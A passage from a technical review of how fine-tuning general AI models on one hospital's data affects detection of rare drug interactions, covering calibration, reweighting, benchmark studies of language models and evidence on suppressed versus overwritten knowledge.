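However, the low threshold works only if the model's small probabilities are accurate. A model that outputs 0.3% when the true figure is 2% will fail to raise an alert when it should. Developers can check this by measuring calibration, which is whether events with a predicted chance of 2% happen about 2% of the time. Few do so, at least in medical imaging. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies of adapted general models and found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10.

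### Too little weight and too little variety

Rare examples cause two problems in training. They have too little weight in the average loss, and there are too few different ones to show the model what the dangerous cases have in common. Developers can fix the first problem by multiplying the loss on each rare example by some factor (reweighting) or by adding extra copies of the rare examples to the training data (oversampling), but neither method adds new information about the rare cases.

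Suppose that three patients in a hospital's records took methotrexate with co-trimoxazole, and all three were older women with urinary infections whose orders listed "Bactrim". The developer can count each case 10,000 times in training, but the data still include only three patients with the interaction. The model can fit them perfectly by learning to raise an alert for older women with urinary infections, or for methotrexate with the word "Bactrim". Neither rule would flag the interaction in a 50-year-old man with a chest infection whose order lists "trimethoprim". Counting the cases more heavily reinforces their accidental features along with the ones that matter.

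Changing the weights is closely related to changing the alert threshold. Elkan gives a formula for how many safe examples to keep so that a model with the usual 50% threshold behaves as if it had a different one. For a threshold of 1/201, the developer should keep 1 in 200, which leaves about 50 of the 9,950 safe lists in the invented data, the same as the number of dangerous ones. So a developer who balances these data half and half has in effect decided that a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without meaning to. Deleting safe lists also leaves the model with less varied examples of them. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and weighing misses against false alarms afterwards, and argues that rebalancing has little effect on the two older kinds of model he examined, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees.

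In neural networks, the effect of the extra weight may fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that reweighting affected networks early in training but mattered less and less as training went on, provided that the network could separate the classes in its training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on artificial data and photographs, found the same. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a theory of why this happens. The basic reason is that once a network gives the correct class of every training example a probability close to 1, the losses are so close to zero that they can remain very small even when multiplied by 10,000.

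A large language model could easily memorise three patients' records, so reweighting them might have little lasting effect. But fine-tuning runs are often short and may end before the effect fades. Byrd and Lipton found that some common training settings, such as a penalty on large model weights, restored part of the effect.

Correcting the logits for frequency avoids this difficulty but does not add variety to the training examples either. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) points out that the correction assumes the model has accurately learned how the answer depends on the input. A model trained on only a handful of examples per answer often has not learned this accurately.

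Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, found this problem in CLIP, a general model of images and text. They adapted CLIP to an image collection with 1,000 classes, some with as few as 5 training images, and used a version of Menon's correction throughout. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on common classes but lowered it on rare ones. Overall accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 73.5% when they trained only the final layer, which assigns images to classes. After full fine-tuning, the model represented new images of a rare class differently from that class's training images. The frequency correction could not help, because the few training images no longer represented the whole class. Training a small fraction of the weights worked better than training all of them.

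### Rare events in four million patient records

Goncalves and colleagues measured how a model's errors depend on the frequency of an event. They used records from about 4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, from 2010 to 2018. The training data contained 717 million events of 78,384 types, including diagnoses, procedures, laboratory tests and medications. The median type appeared about 20 times. The researchers split the types into ten groups by frequency. The three rarest groups covered types that appeared between one and five times, and the most common group covered those that appeared more than about 2,050 times. This group made up 98.6% of the events in the test data, so the other nine groups together could hardly affect the model's average error.

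EHRAdapt connects patient records to an existing language model without changing the model's weights. It represents each event as the sum of two lists of numbers. The first comes from the event's written description, which a separate model trained on medical vocabularies converts into numbers. A conversion step shared by all events then fits these numbers to the language model. The second list is a correction that EHRAdapt learns for each event from the patient records. A rare event can benefit from the shared step because its description resembles those of more common events, but its correction depends on the few times it appears in the records.

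The researchers trained EHRAdapt on each of three language models, with both parts or with one missing, and tested how well each version predicted the next event in new patients' records. The table gives the average loss in nats, where lower is better.

| | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.847 | 2.806 | 2.799 |
| Without the description | 2.959 | 2.937 | 2.976 |
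| Without the learned correction | 3.217 | 3.129 | 3.090 |

The learned correction matters more than the description for average loss, but the description matters more for rare events. Removing the description harmed predictions of the rarest events over ten times as much as predictions of the most common ones, and the harm shrank steadily as events became more frequent. Removing the correction improved predictions for the three rarest groups and worsened them for events of medium and high frequency. It became more harmful than removing the description at around the fifth-rarest group, whose events appeared between 9 and 20 times. A developer who could keep only one part and chose it by average loss would therefore get worse predictions of rare events than by keeping the other.

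Two things could explain why the correction hurts rare events. First, one or two appearances may be too few to learn a useful correction from. Second, the model scores every possible event at every point in a record, so training adjusts an event's correction even when the event is absent. For an event that appears once in 717 million, nearly all the adjustments come from records without it. Giving the correction more capacity lowered the average loss but did not consistently help the two rarest groups.

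In another test, on the smallest OLMo model, the researchers shuffled the descriptions among events of the same type, so that one diagnosis might receive another's description. The loss rose by 2.4 nats in the rarest group and 3.6 in the next, which means that the typical probability of the right answer fell to about 1/11 and 1/35 of its previous value. In the most common group, that probability fell by about 4%. Because the average loss weights each group by its frequency, it rose by only 0.042 nats.

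Goncalves and colleagues then tested whether the models could help recognise infectious diseases, including six groups of rare ones, from two months of a patient's history. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect model. EHRAdapt scored 0.233 to 0.247 on the rare groups, against 0.190 for the best competing method, which only counted events. Removing the description lowered the score by 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points on the rare diseases and by 1.3 to 2.5 on seven more common ones. Removing the learned correction lowered the score on the rare diseases by 0.9 to 2.1 points, although removing it had improved the prediction of rare events. A patient with a rare disease may have mostly common events in the preceding weeks, such as a fever or a blood test, and the correction helps the model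 interpret those.

One competing method resembles local fine-tuning more closely. The researchers wrote out the same patient records as text and used LoRA to fine-tune the three language models on them. Scores for recognising respiratory illness rose from 0.53–0.57 to 0.67–0.70. On the rare infections, two models' scores fell, from 0.126 to 0.098 and from 0.114 to 0.088, while the third's rose from 0.113 to 0.117. These declines may not be due to fine-tuning at all. Scores on the seven more common infections fell too, and the researchers also extracted information from the fine-tuned models differently, by averaging over the whole record instead of using its last word. They suspect that this averaging diluted the few events that point to an infection.

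The study covered one health system and omitted laboratory values. It tested how well models predict events and diagnoses, not whether they recognise dangerous drug pairs. It is still strong evidence that average loss is a poor guide to performance on rare events, because the pattern held across three language models.

### When rare outcomes are not harder

Rare outcomes are not always harder to predict. *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes a patient's history and a question, such as whether the patient will die within a year, and estimates the probability directly. The paper compares it with a model that simulates 20 possible futures for each patient and counts how many contain the event. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, about 98% of patients will have no simulated future that contains it, so the simulation will give them all an estimate of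 zero.

Chandak and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the event than to a random patient without it. They then correlated accuracy with prevalence, the share of patients who have the event. A negative correlation means the model did better on rarer events.

| Records | Questions | EveryQuery | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
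| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 38 | −0.40 | +0.11 |
| NWICU (intensive care) | 27 | −0.59 | not given |
| Large academic medical centre | 100 | −0.38 | +0.45 |

The +0.11 could easily be due to chance. At the medical centre, though, the simulation clearly did worse on rare events, while EveryQuery did better on them. So part of the difference comes from how a model produces its answer, not from how rare the event is.

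A rare outcome can also have clear warning signs. At the medical centre, 1% of patients died within a year, and EveryQuery predicted those deaths with an AUROC of 0.921. Its AUROC was 0.543, hardly better than guessing, for predicting whether a patient would have another outpatient visit within a year, which 73% did. The simulation also predicted deaths better than visits, with AUROCs of 0.855 and 0.720. So EveryQuery's negative correlation partly reflects weak predictions for some common events.

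These outcomes affected a small share of patients, but there were still many cases. The medical centre's training data covered about 1.65 million patients, 1% of whom would be roughly 16,500. When Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison with randomly generated questions, they dropped any question with fewer than 40 positive cases. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a drug pair that appears only twice. AUROC also doesn't measure how many false alarms a ward would get.

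Choosing the training data differently may also weaken the link between rarity and error. In *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) started with a trusted reference set of about 5,000 three-dimensional abdominal CT scans and the radiologists' reports on them. They then searched a pool of 35,000 scans from two institutions for those whose images and reports most resembled the reference set. A model trained on the best 4,500 matches had almost the same average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as a model trained on about 15,000 scans from one institution (0.742 and 0.741).

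Across 30 findings, the correlation between a finding's frequency in the training data and the model's F1 score on it was 0.35 for the larger dataset and −0.16 for the selected one. The selection had reduced the share of several very common findings and increased that of some rare ones. With only 30 findings, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.36 in size to be statistically significant by the usual test, so neither figure is clearly different from zero. The researchers treat the result as descriptive.

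The researchers also tried balancing the reference set so that rare findings made up more of it. Average F1 fell by 10% to 14%, and the average for the ten rarest findings fell by 8% to 10%. They suspect that a balanced reference set does not necessarily produce a balanced selection. Selection can also only choose examples that are in the pool, which may not include a dangerous drug pair.

For a drug pair with few or no examples, a model has to rely on what it has learned about similar drugs. This works well if the pair has the same effects as similar, more common pairs. For example, a model that has learned that one drug slows the elimination of methotrexate may correctly predict that a close chemical relative does too. But a model that learns mainly from uneventful courses of other antibiotics in patients on methotrexate will wrongly predict that trimethoprim is also safe, unless it has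 retained the fact that trimethoprim and methotrexate block the same enzyme.

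## How well general models detect drug interactions

Local fine-tuning cannot erase knowledge that the general model never had. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that general models recognise most serious interactions when asked about them directly. But the results vary so much with the model and the question that a hospital would have to test its own model before fine-tuning it.

### Finding the dangerous pair in a short list

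In December 2025, Blotske and colleagues published a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B and Meta's LLaMA3-70B. They wrote 750 scenarios, split evenly between three tasks, with interactions graded from A to X. Three pharmacists reviewed each scenario.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o-mini | MedGemma-27B | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a proposed grade for two drugs is correct | 50% | 61.0% | 50.1% | 59.8% |
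| Choose which of two drugs interacts with a third | 50% | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% |
| Find the interacting pair among 4 to 6 drugs | 7–17% | 71.3% | 80.0% | 68.6% |

Recall on the first task, 38% to 62%, measures the share of correct grades that a model accepted, so the low scores do not mean that the models missed interactions. A model could recognize that two drugs are dangerous together and still lose the point for accepting grade D when the database lists grade X.

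The third task is closest to checking a prescription, but it is easier because every list contained an interaction and the prompt told the model to name one pair. The model never had to decide whether to raise an alert, whereas most lists checked on a ward have no severe interaction. The lists were also short, while Blotske and colleagues cite averages of 7 to 15 drugs for hospital patients.

The results for grade X, the pairs that doctors should avoid, are uncertain. Blotske and colleagues write that the models missed 24% to 30% of these pairs in the third task, but their results table implies 20% to 26%. The test contained 92 lists with a grade X pair and 77 with a grade D pair, yet the table's counts fit 77 for X and 92 for D, so two of its rows may be swapped. If so, the models missed 15% to 28% of the grade X pairs. In all three ranges, the weakest model missed at least a quarter of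 the pairs.

Similarly, in the second task, LLaMA3-70B's reported accuracy of 81.5% falls outside its published 95% confidence interval of 93.2% to 98.4%. If the interval is right and the accuracy is wrong, LLaMA3-70B was the best of the three models on this task instead of the worst.

The missed interactions were fairly well known. They included enoxaparin with alteplase, which can cause severe bleeding, and co-trimoxazole with spironolactone, which can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels. Blotske and colleagues expect that a clinical pharmacist would have stepped in before a patient received such a pair.

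The models could also give a different answer when asked the same question again. Blotske and colleagues asked each model every question nine times, with a setting that allows some randomness. In the first task, the models were right all nine times on only 31% to 43% of questions. If the accuracies in the table are averages over the nine runs, each model must have changed its answer on roughly a fifth of the questions or more. For the other two tasks, the consistency scores are almost identical to the accuracies. The paper defines consistency in two ways, one of which is the same as accuracy, so these scores may not measure how stable the answers were.

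### Too many alerts in intensive care

Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5 with UpToDate's interaction checker, a commercial rule-based system, in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (September 2026). In September 2025, they gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Bursa, Turkey, and asked it to report only interactions of grade D or X on the scale UpToDate uses.

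ChatGPT-5 raised 726 alerts, about seven per patient. Only 80 (11%) matched an interaction that UpToDate graded D or X. Another 297 matched a milder interaction, and 349 matched none. Some of the 349 may have had a basis, because the study did not count deliberate combinations, such as two blood-pressure drugs, as interactions. Still, ChatGPT-5 raised at least one alert for each of the 17 patients in whom UpToDate found no severe interaction.

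Despite all these alerts, the model missed 25 grade D interactions. The researchers do not say how many grade X interactions it missed. If it missed none, it found 80 of the 105 severe interactions, or 76%.

The paper's headline sensitivity of 69.8% covers only the 84 patients with a severe interaction and measures how often ChatGPT-5 and UpToDate agreed on whether the grade was D or X. If UpToDate graded an interaction D and the model graded it X, the answer counted as wrong, although a doctor would have seen an alert either way. The paper also seems to have swapped sensitivity and positive predictive value. With UpToDate as the reference, the published counts give a sensitivity of 44 out of 54, or 81.5%, which the paper reports as the positive predictive value.

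Ceylan and colleagues also report a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which is impossible if 84 of 101 patients had at least one. This further inconsistency casts some doubt on the underlying data, but an error of this kind would not easily explain such a large excess of alerts.

Earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes had the opposite problem and found too few interactions. Ceylan and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which ChatGPT found 80 interactions and conventional checkers found 280. They add that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers to 90% of repeated prompts.

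A model built for medicine may raise fewer false alarms. In *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients*, Sivakumar, Ajeet Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Katana AI, a healthcare model, on the charts of 39 surgical patients between September 2025 and February 2026. Of the 125 interactions it flagged, 117 (93.6%) were correct according to the British National Formulary, a standard prescribing reference, compared with 85.9% for pharmacists. ChatGPT did much worse. However, 93.6% is a positive predictive value, which a model could reach by flagging only the obvious interactions and missing many others. The paper is also a June 2026 preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

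### Same cases, very different alerts

*Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025) describes a test of five models on 500 fictitious patients who had just had a wisdom tooth removed. Each patient received a painkiller, an antibiotic and a steroid on top of their long-term medicines. Three oral surgeons agreed on a grade for the most serious interaction in each case, and each model also graded it. The researchers treated grades D and X as requiring action. They ran the two DeepSeek models in July 2025 and the others in October 2025.

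| Model | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 18% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | about 56% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 98% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 42% |

The percentages imply that 50 of the 500 patients had an interaction requiring action. DeepSeek-Chat missed 41 of them but had the highest overall accuracy, 91.8%, because it raised no false alarms. A checker that never raised an alert would have been 90% accurate. ChatGPT-5 missed only one patient but raised about 195 false alarms, or about four for every correct alert.

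Much of this difference seems to come from where each model sets the threshold between C ("monitor") and D ("consider changing the treatment"). When the researchers used the grades as a risk score, the AUROCs were fairly close, from 0.70 for DeepSeek-Chat to 0.78 for ChatGPT-5. At least 95% of each model's grades were within one step of the surgeons' grade, so at least 18 of DeepSeek-Chat's 41 misses must have been patients it graded C instead of D. Treating C as an alert would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

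ChatGPT-5's recall of 98% may overstate how well it detects interactions. Each model gave a single grade per patient, so it could get the right grade by noticing the wrong interaction. Hardly any of the cases were grade X, and patients received the same three types of drug after surgery, which limited the variety of interactions. The surgeons' consensus, used as the reference, could also be wrong, even though they could consult interaction databases.

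### When nobody asks about interactions

In the tests above, the model was told to look for interactions. A doctor might instead ask which drug to prescribe, and the model would have to notice the danger unprompted. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) simulated this with 2,443 conversations between doctors and patients, 1,380 of which involved a drug interaction. The model read a conversation and chose one of three drugs. One did not treat the patient's condition, one treated it but was dangerous for this patient, and one was supposed to be effective and safe.

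The eight models, all older ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, chose the safe drug in 28.2% of the interaction cases on average, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 38.1%. The below-chance average suggests that the models tended towards a wrong answer, most likely the dangerous drug, since it suited the patient's symptoms.

But the answer key may also be partly wrong. Zhao and colleagues automatically picked a "safe" drug that treated the condition and didn't share the particular interaction or contraindication (a patient's condition that rules out a drug) the conversation was built around. That drug could still interact with something else the patient was taking. GPT-4 then scored the cases for realism and accuracy. A pharmacist could have estimated how often the key was wrong by checking a sample of a few hundred cases.

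Zhao and colleagues conclude that models struggle most when a conversation only implies a risk. This is plausible, but they do not report separate results for implied and stated risks. They do show that the models did better on contraindications than on interactions, with an average of 44.2%.

### Interactions between unfamiliar drugs

A model can do well on an interaction test by learning which drugs interact with many others. If it has trained on hundreds of interactions involving warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, "Yes" is a good guess for any other pair that includes warfarin. ColdDDI, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, prevents this shortcut by keeping some drugs, not just some pairs, out of training. The researchers set aside 380 of their 1,900 drugs at random and trained models only on pairs of the remaining 1,520. They then tested each model on pairs that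 included none, one or two of the 380 drugs.

All nine methods got worse as the drugs became less familiar. DeepDDI, an older method that compares chemical structures, found 96% of interactions between two familiar drugs, 68% when one drug was new and 51% when both were. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion weights, was also fine-tuned with LoRA. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 for two familiar drugs to 0.76 for two new ones, where its recall was 65%.

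High scores are hard to interpret when the test drugs were not kept out of training. *LLMs for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, February 2025) reported that a fine-tuned model with 2.7 billion weights had a recall of 97.8% and an accuracy of 91.9% on balanced data. Liang and colleagues list this work among those that did not keep the test drugs out, so part of the model's success may come from having trained on the same drugs.

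"New" in ColdDDI only means that a drug was missing from the training pairs. All 1,900 drugs have regulatory approval, so a language model's pretraining data probably included text about most of them.

Liang and colleagues also sorted the interactions by whether DrugBank records a direct link between the two drugs. For a pharmacokinetic interaction, the link is an enzyme or transporter that both drugs interact with, as when one drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down the other. For a pharmacodynamic interaction, it is a target in the body that both drugs act on. The table gives the recall of the fine-tuned 1B model for pairs of two new drugs.

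| Kind of interaction | Share of all interactions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacokinetic, shared enzyme or transporter | 29.6% | 89% |
| Pharmacokinetic, no recorded link | 22.6% | 40% |
| Pharmacodynamic, shared target | 3.8% | 93% |
| Pharmacodynamic, no recorded link | 43.9% | 62% |

Two thirds of the interactions, including the one between aspirin and warfarin, have no recorded link. Aspirin stops blood platelets from clumping, while warfarin lowers the level of several clotting proteins. The two drugs share no target, but both make bleeding more likely.

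Methotrexate with trimethoprim could fall into either group. The two drugs block the same enzyme, but trimethoprim's intended target is the bacterial version. The pair counts as linked through that enzyme only if DrugBank also lists the human version as one of trimethoprim's targets.

The recall figures are averages over three random splits of a smaller set of 800 drugs, and they varied a lot between splits. On average, recall was 40 percentage points higher for linked pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 14 to 66, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

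A missing link might only mean that DrugBank is incomplete. To check, the researchers added data from three other databases, which linked 38,590 previously unlinked pairs. Under a slightly looser definition of a link, the gap narrowed from 43 to 40 points, so links missing from DrugBank do not seem to explain most of it.

The model appears to have found linked pairs mainly by matching names listed under both drugs. The prompt listed each drug's known enzymes, transporters and targets, so any shared one appeared twice. When the researchers replaced the shared names with a placeholder, the AUROC fell by 0.08 for linked pharmacokinetic pairs and barely changed for unlinked ones. In another experiment, they stopped the model from drawing directly on the listed facts when it produced its answer, and the AUROC for linked pairs fell by about 0.2. Blocking direct use of the drug names instead made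 almost no difference to linked pairs.

Two older methods, TIGER and MKG-FENN, also used DrugBank's information on enzymes and targets, but their predictions hardly depended on whether a link existed, so having that information was not enough by itself.

### Recalling an interaction or working it out

A general model probably recalls well-known interactions such as methotrexate with trimethoprim. For a pair that few texts mention, or one whose warning the model no longer recalls, it has to infer the danger from what each drug does.

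ColdDDI suggests that a model can detect an interaction when the two drugs share an enzyme, transporter or target and the prompt includes the relevant facts. A hospital's medication list does not contain those facts, so a model would have to rely on what it learned in training. Recall on a ward would therefore probably be lower than the measured 89% to 93%. Even with the facts in the prompt, the fine-tuned model missed 38% to 60% of interactions without a direct link. Detecting these requires tracing each drug's effects through several steps to a common result, as with aspirin and warfarin.

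Model size made little difference within the range that Liang and colleagues tested, although a larger model might be expected to reason better than one with a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.80, with no steady improvement as size increased.

Without fine-tuning, the same open models scored between 0.46 and 0.55, so close to guessing that a better alert threshold could not have made them useful. Two large commercial models, also without fine-tuning, did much better, with GPT-4o scoring 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 0.75.

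These scores may underestimate what general models can do. The prompt limited the open models to one-word answers, so they could not write out intermediate steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also the newest general model in the studies described here, none of which covers a model released in the second half of 2026.

### Agreement with a database and rare pairs

The 1,900 drugs in ColdDDI can form about 1.8 million pairs, and DrugBank lists 31% of them as interacting. Most of these interactions cannot be dangerous enough to justify an alert, because otherwise hospitals could hardly treat anyone who takes several drugs. ColdDDI does not separate severe interactions from minor ones, so a model's recall on it does not show how well the model detects the most dangerous ones.

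Grading interactions by severity helps, but it does not show whether an alert would prevent harm. Ceylan and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 no doses or kidney results, so it could not have distinguished a weekly dose of methotrexate from a high dose for cancer. They also did not follow the patients to see who was harmed.

None of these studies breaks down its results by how often patients take the two drugs together. ColdDDI comes closest, grouping its results by how many training pairs had the same type of interaction, such as "slows the other drug's excretion". The fine-tuned 1B model found 77% of interactions whose type had at most 100 training examples, and 68% of those whose type had more than 20,000. This gives no sign that rare types are harder to detect, but the rarest group contained only 61 test pairs, and Liang and colleagues had removed every type with fewer than ten pairs.

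A common type of interaction can include drug pairs that hardly any patients take together. Slower excretion, for example, is the second most common type in the dataset, with 96,650 pairs, and a single hospital may never see most of them.

Rare interactions were a much bigger problem when the model had to identify the type of interaction. Liang and colleagues had it choose among 215 types. It was right for 76% of interactions between familiar drugs but only 34% of those between two new drugs, and it never correctly identified many of the rare types.

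## What fine-tuning on one hospital's data does to rare cases

Local fine-tuning could stop a general model from flagging methotrexate with trimethoprim through suppression, overwriting or learned silence. In suppression, training lowers the score for "alert" but the knowledge stays in the weights. In overwriting, training changes the weights that held the knowledge. In learned silence, a model trained on clinical notes learns not to mention interactions. Experiments on image models clearly show suppression, and experiments on language models show overwriting, but the evidence for learned silence is indirect. None of the experiments below tested drug interactions.

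### Why training only lowers the score of an absent class

The earlier formula for "Yes" and "No" extends to any number of answers. If answer c has the logit z_c, its probability is

p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)).

If r is the right answer, the loss, −ln p, works out as

loss = −z_r + ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)).

Raising z_c slightly changes the second term at a rate of p_c. It changes the first term at a rate of −1 if c is the right answer, and not at all otherwise. The slope of the loss is therefore the predicted probability minus the label,

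slope = p_c − y_c,

where the label y_c is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. Training moves each logit against its slope, by the learning rate times (y_c − p_c). The right answer's logit rises and all the others fall.

An absent class is a category that the general model had learned but that does not appear in the fine-tuning data. Its label is 0 in every fine-tuning example, so every example pushes its logit down.

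Suppose a general model gives a dangerous prescription a score of 2.0 for "severe" and 1.0 for "none", so the probability of "severe" is 0.73. Every example in the hospital's data is labeled "none". At a learning rate of 0.1, the first example lowers the score for "severe" by 0.073 and raises the score for "none" by the same amount. If each example changes this prescription's scores as much as it changes the scores for its own prescription, the scores reach about 0.5 and 2.5 after some 50 examples, and the probability of "severe" is 0.12. The changes shrink as the probability falls, so widening the gap by another 3 points would take about 720 more examples, but each one still lowers the probability of "severe".

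Adding 3 to the new score for "severe" raises it to 3.5, against 2.5, and the probability is 0.73 again. Correcting scores this way after training is a form of recalibration.

In a real model, training changes the scores by changing weights. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, analyse this for the final layer of a network, where each class has its own list of weights. Training on an example moves the weights of its class towards the example's features (the numbers by which the network represents an input) and moves the weights of other classes away from them. If a class is absent from the training data, its weights are only moved away. One of their examples of where this could happen is a specialised hospital that sees only some of the diseases a shared model must recognise.

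The score for "severe" falls further for a prescription outside the training data the more its features resemble those of the training examples. A medication list with both methotrexate and trimethoprim shares features with every uneventful list containing either drug, so its score could fall a long way even if no training example contains both.

Experiments agree with the derivation. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026), researchers took a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes and continued its training without three of them. The network adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's score, and the biases of the three missing classes ended up well below the rest. A new network trained only on the other seven classes developed the same pattern.

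Much of the earlier evidence comes from federated learning, in which several institutions train copies of a shared model on their own data and then combine the weights. The local training step closely resembles fine-tuning on one hospital's data. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) reported that local training tends to erase what the shared model had learned about classes absent from the local data. *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning* (2023) reported severe loss for missing classes and for classes with only a few local examples, while the most common classes improved. A model may therefore get worse at recognizing a rare interaction even if the hospital's data includes a few cases of it.

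Developers can also remove the push during training. *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a loss that ignores classes missing from the local data, and Li and colleagues limit how far the weights of such classes can move. Both methods work only when the missing item is its own class, and a single drug pair usually is not.

### Image models that kept what they seemed to lose

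In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) examined which part of a model fine-tuning damages. They built on work by Tu and colleagues, who had fine-tuned image classifiers on only some of their classes and found that accuracy on the others collapsed. For the first of three groups of image collections, Mai and colleagues took a network that recognised 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, fine-tuned it on drawings or sketches of half of the classes, and tested it on drawings or sketches of all of them. A hospital does roughly the same thing when it adapts a model to its own style of record using only the cases it has.

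Accuracy on the classes in the fine-tuning data rose from 23.5% to 81.3%. On the absent classes, it fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

The researchers also tested whether the fine-tuned network could still tell the absent classes apart. Instead of using its final scores, they averaged the features of some held-out images of each class and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. By this measure, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%, so the features had improved even for classes missing from the fine-tuning data. In a second test, they limited the fine-tuned network's choices to the absent classes, and it did as well as before or better. Fine-tuning did nearly all its damage by making the absent classes' scores too low relative to those of the other classes.

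The weights of the absent classes had all moved in nearly the same direction, which kept the scores of those classes in the same order. Adding one constant to all these scores could therefore restore many correct answers. The table gives accuracy on the absent classes, averaged within each group of image collections. VTAB covers varied image-recognition tasks, and Office-Home contains everyday objects in several visual styles.

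| | Drawings and sketches | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.8% | 57.4% | 65.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 3.5% | 39.1% | 22.4% |
| Constant from the average score gap | 30.5% | 48.2% | 44.9% |
| Constant from a practice split | 54.0% | 67.8% | 63.1% |
| Constant from the test data | 47.6% | 62.8% | 66.9% |

The last row shows roughly what recalibration can achieve, but it requires labelled examples of the absent classes. The methods in the two rows above it use only the fine-tuning data, and neither was reliable. The average-gap method measures how far the scores of absent classes lie below those of wrong answers from the fine-tuning classes. It recovered only about half of the loss on Office-Home. The practice-split method treats some fine-tuning classes as if they were absent and looks for the constant that balances the two groups. On VTAB, it overcorrected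 so much that accuracy over all classes fell to 57.4%, from 62.8% without correction.

Mai and colleagues attribute the better features to similarity between images. When training adjusts the features for one image, it shifts those of similar images in a similar way, so learning to read sketches of some animals helps with sketches of others. The gains were smaller when the fine-tuning classes were all dogs or all mammals and the absent classes included televisions and trucks. In a hospital, learning that "MTX" means methotrexate could likewise make a model better at reading a prescription, even if it no longer flags the danger.

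The results also depend on the optimiser, the procedure that turns slopes into changes to the model's weights. With plain gradient descent, the features of absent classes remained intact over a wide range of settings. Adam and similar optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, noticeably damaged those features when settings were poorly chosen, although small enough learning rates avoided this. Developers commonly train language models with Adam or a variant of it.

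Mai and colleagues focused on fine-tuning all the weights rather than LoRA. When they froze the final layer and trained everything else, the features of absent classes were worse than after full fine-tuning (36.3% against 50.5% on the drawings and sketches). They suspect that freezing the layer pushed the bias against absent classes into the features. Developers often freeze a language model's output layer when they use LoRA, so this result might apply to LoRA too.

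### What recalibration cannot restore

In these experiments, every absent class had its own score, but a checker that answers "Yes" or "No" has no separate score for methotrexate with trimethoprim. Adding 3 to the score for "Yes" multiplies the odds of danger by about 20 for every prescription, which is equivalent to lowering the alert threshold from 50% to about 5%. The model may then catch the missed pair, but it will also raise a false alarm for every harmless list it had scored between 5% and 50%. Mai and colleagues gave absent and fine-tuning classes similar importance when they looked for the best constant. On a ward, harmless lists vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so the same correction would produce far more false alarms for each dangerous pair it caught.

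A developer could add the 3 points only to pairs on a list of known severe interactions, but software with such a list can raise the alert without the model.

Some of the damage may also lie outside the scores. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and name them. They fine-tuned a detector called OWLv2 on a narrow set of categories, then tested it on 21,861 objects from other categories it had learned in pretraining. Average precision, which requires both the right place and the right name, fell from 55.6 to 7.2. The share of objects the detector still roughly located fell much less, from 98% to 78%.

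Most of the loss was therefore in naming objects, as Mai and colleagues' results would suggest. But the detector also stopped proposing boxes for about a fifth of the objects it had located before. Bui and colleagues point out that recalibration cannot repair this, because shifting the scores together does not change which candidate boxes rank highest. Testing on the fine-tuned categories did not reveal this loss. Two versions of another detector were equally accurate on those categories but differed by 11 percentage points in the share of other objects they located.

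### How language models overwrite old knowledge

A language model's outputs, too, can change long before the knowledge behind them does. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in six ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six. The omitted expansions soon disappeared from the models' output, but when one appeared in the input, the models still interpreted it correctly and predicted what came next. The models lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

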